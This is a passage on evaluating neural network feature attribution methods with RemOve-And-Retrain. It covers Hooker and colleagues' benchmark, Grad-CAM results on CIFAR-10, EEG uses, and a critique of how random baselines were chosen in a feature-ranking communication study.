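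For photographs, ROAR replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from random weights. Hooker and colleagues did this five times for each setting, with ResNet-50 on three image collections. After they replaced 90 per cent of ImageNet pixels at random, a retrained network classified 63.53 per cent of images correctly, compared with 76.68 per cent for intact images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent.

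"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, along with versions that combine the results for 15 noisy copies of each image. The three basic methods ranked features no better than chance. Averaging the results across the noisy copies didn't help, but averaging their squares or taking their variance gave much better rankings than chance. The study didn't include CAM, Grad-CAM or attention modules.

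Later studies applied ROAR to Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, where retraining takes less compute. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which retrained three times per setting, Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports a good result for Grad-CAM, but suggests that its smooth maps helped. The paper's own method did about as well when its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps, probably because a network can fill in isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing patch.

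A ranking of named variables avoids another difficulty with ROAR. When the removed pixels differ from image to image, the shape of the gap can reveal the object, but removing the same variables from every example gives the network no such clue. This advantage disappears if each class has its own ranking. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain recordings, using average maps for people with and without autism and for each facial emotion, and compared the results with random removal. If the removed features differed between emotions, the retrained network could have recognised an emotion from which features were missing.

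Comparisons with random selection also need careful interpretation. In *Scalable Multi-Task Semantic Communication System with Feature Importance Ranking*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) rank the features that a network extracts from photographs of vehicles, so that a transmitter can send the most important ones first. They call their method Grad-CAM but use only the gradient, without multiplying it by the activations. After retraining with the selected features, the system recognised individual vehicles 69.6 per cent of the time over a noisy connection. They report that this was 40 per cent better than sending the first features in the list and 212 per cent better than sending random ones, which implies accuracies of about 50 and 22 per cent.

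The feature order in the list should be arbitrary, so the first features should be no better than a fixed random set. The large gap suggests that the random set changed between transmissions, which would have kept the network from adapting to it. A fair random baseline uses one set throughout training and testing, then repeats the whole procedure with other sets.

The same procedure could compare Grad-CAM with attention weights directly. In Ribalta and colleagues' networks, both methods can score the same positions along the spectrum after the first block, where each value depends on only six bands. Retraining on the same number of top bands from each ranking, with the same data splits, would show which ranking preserves more accuracy.
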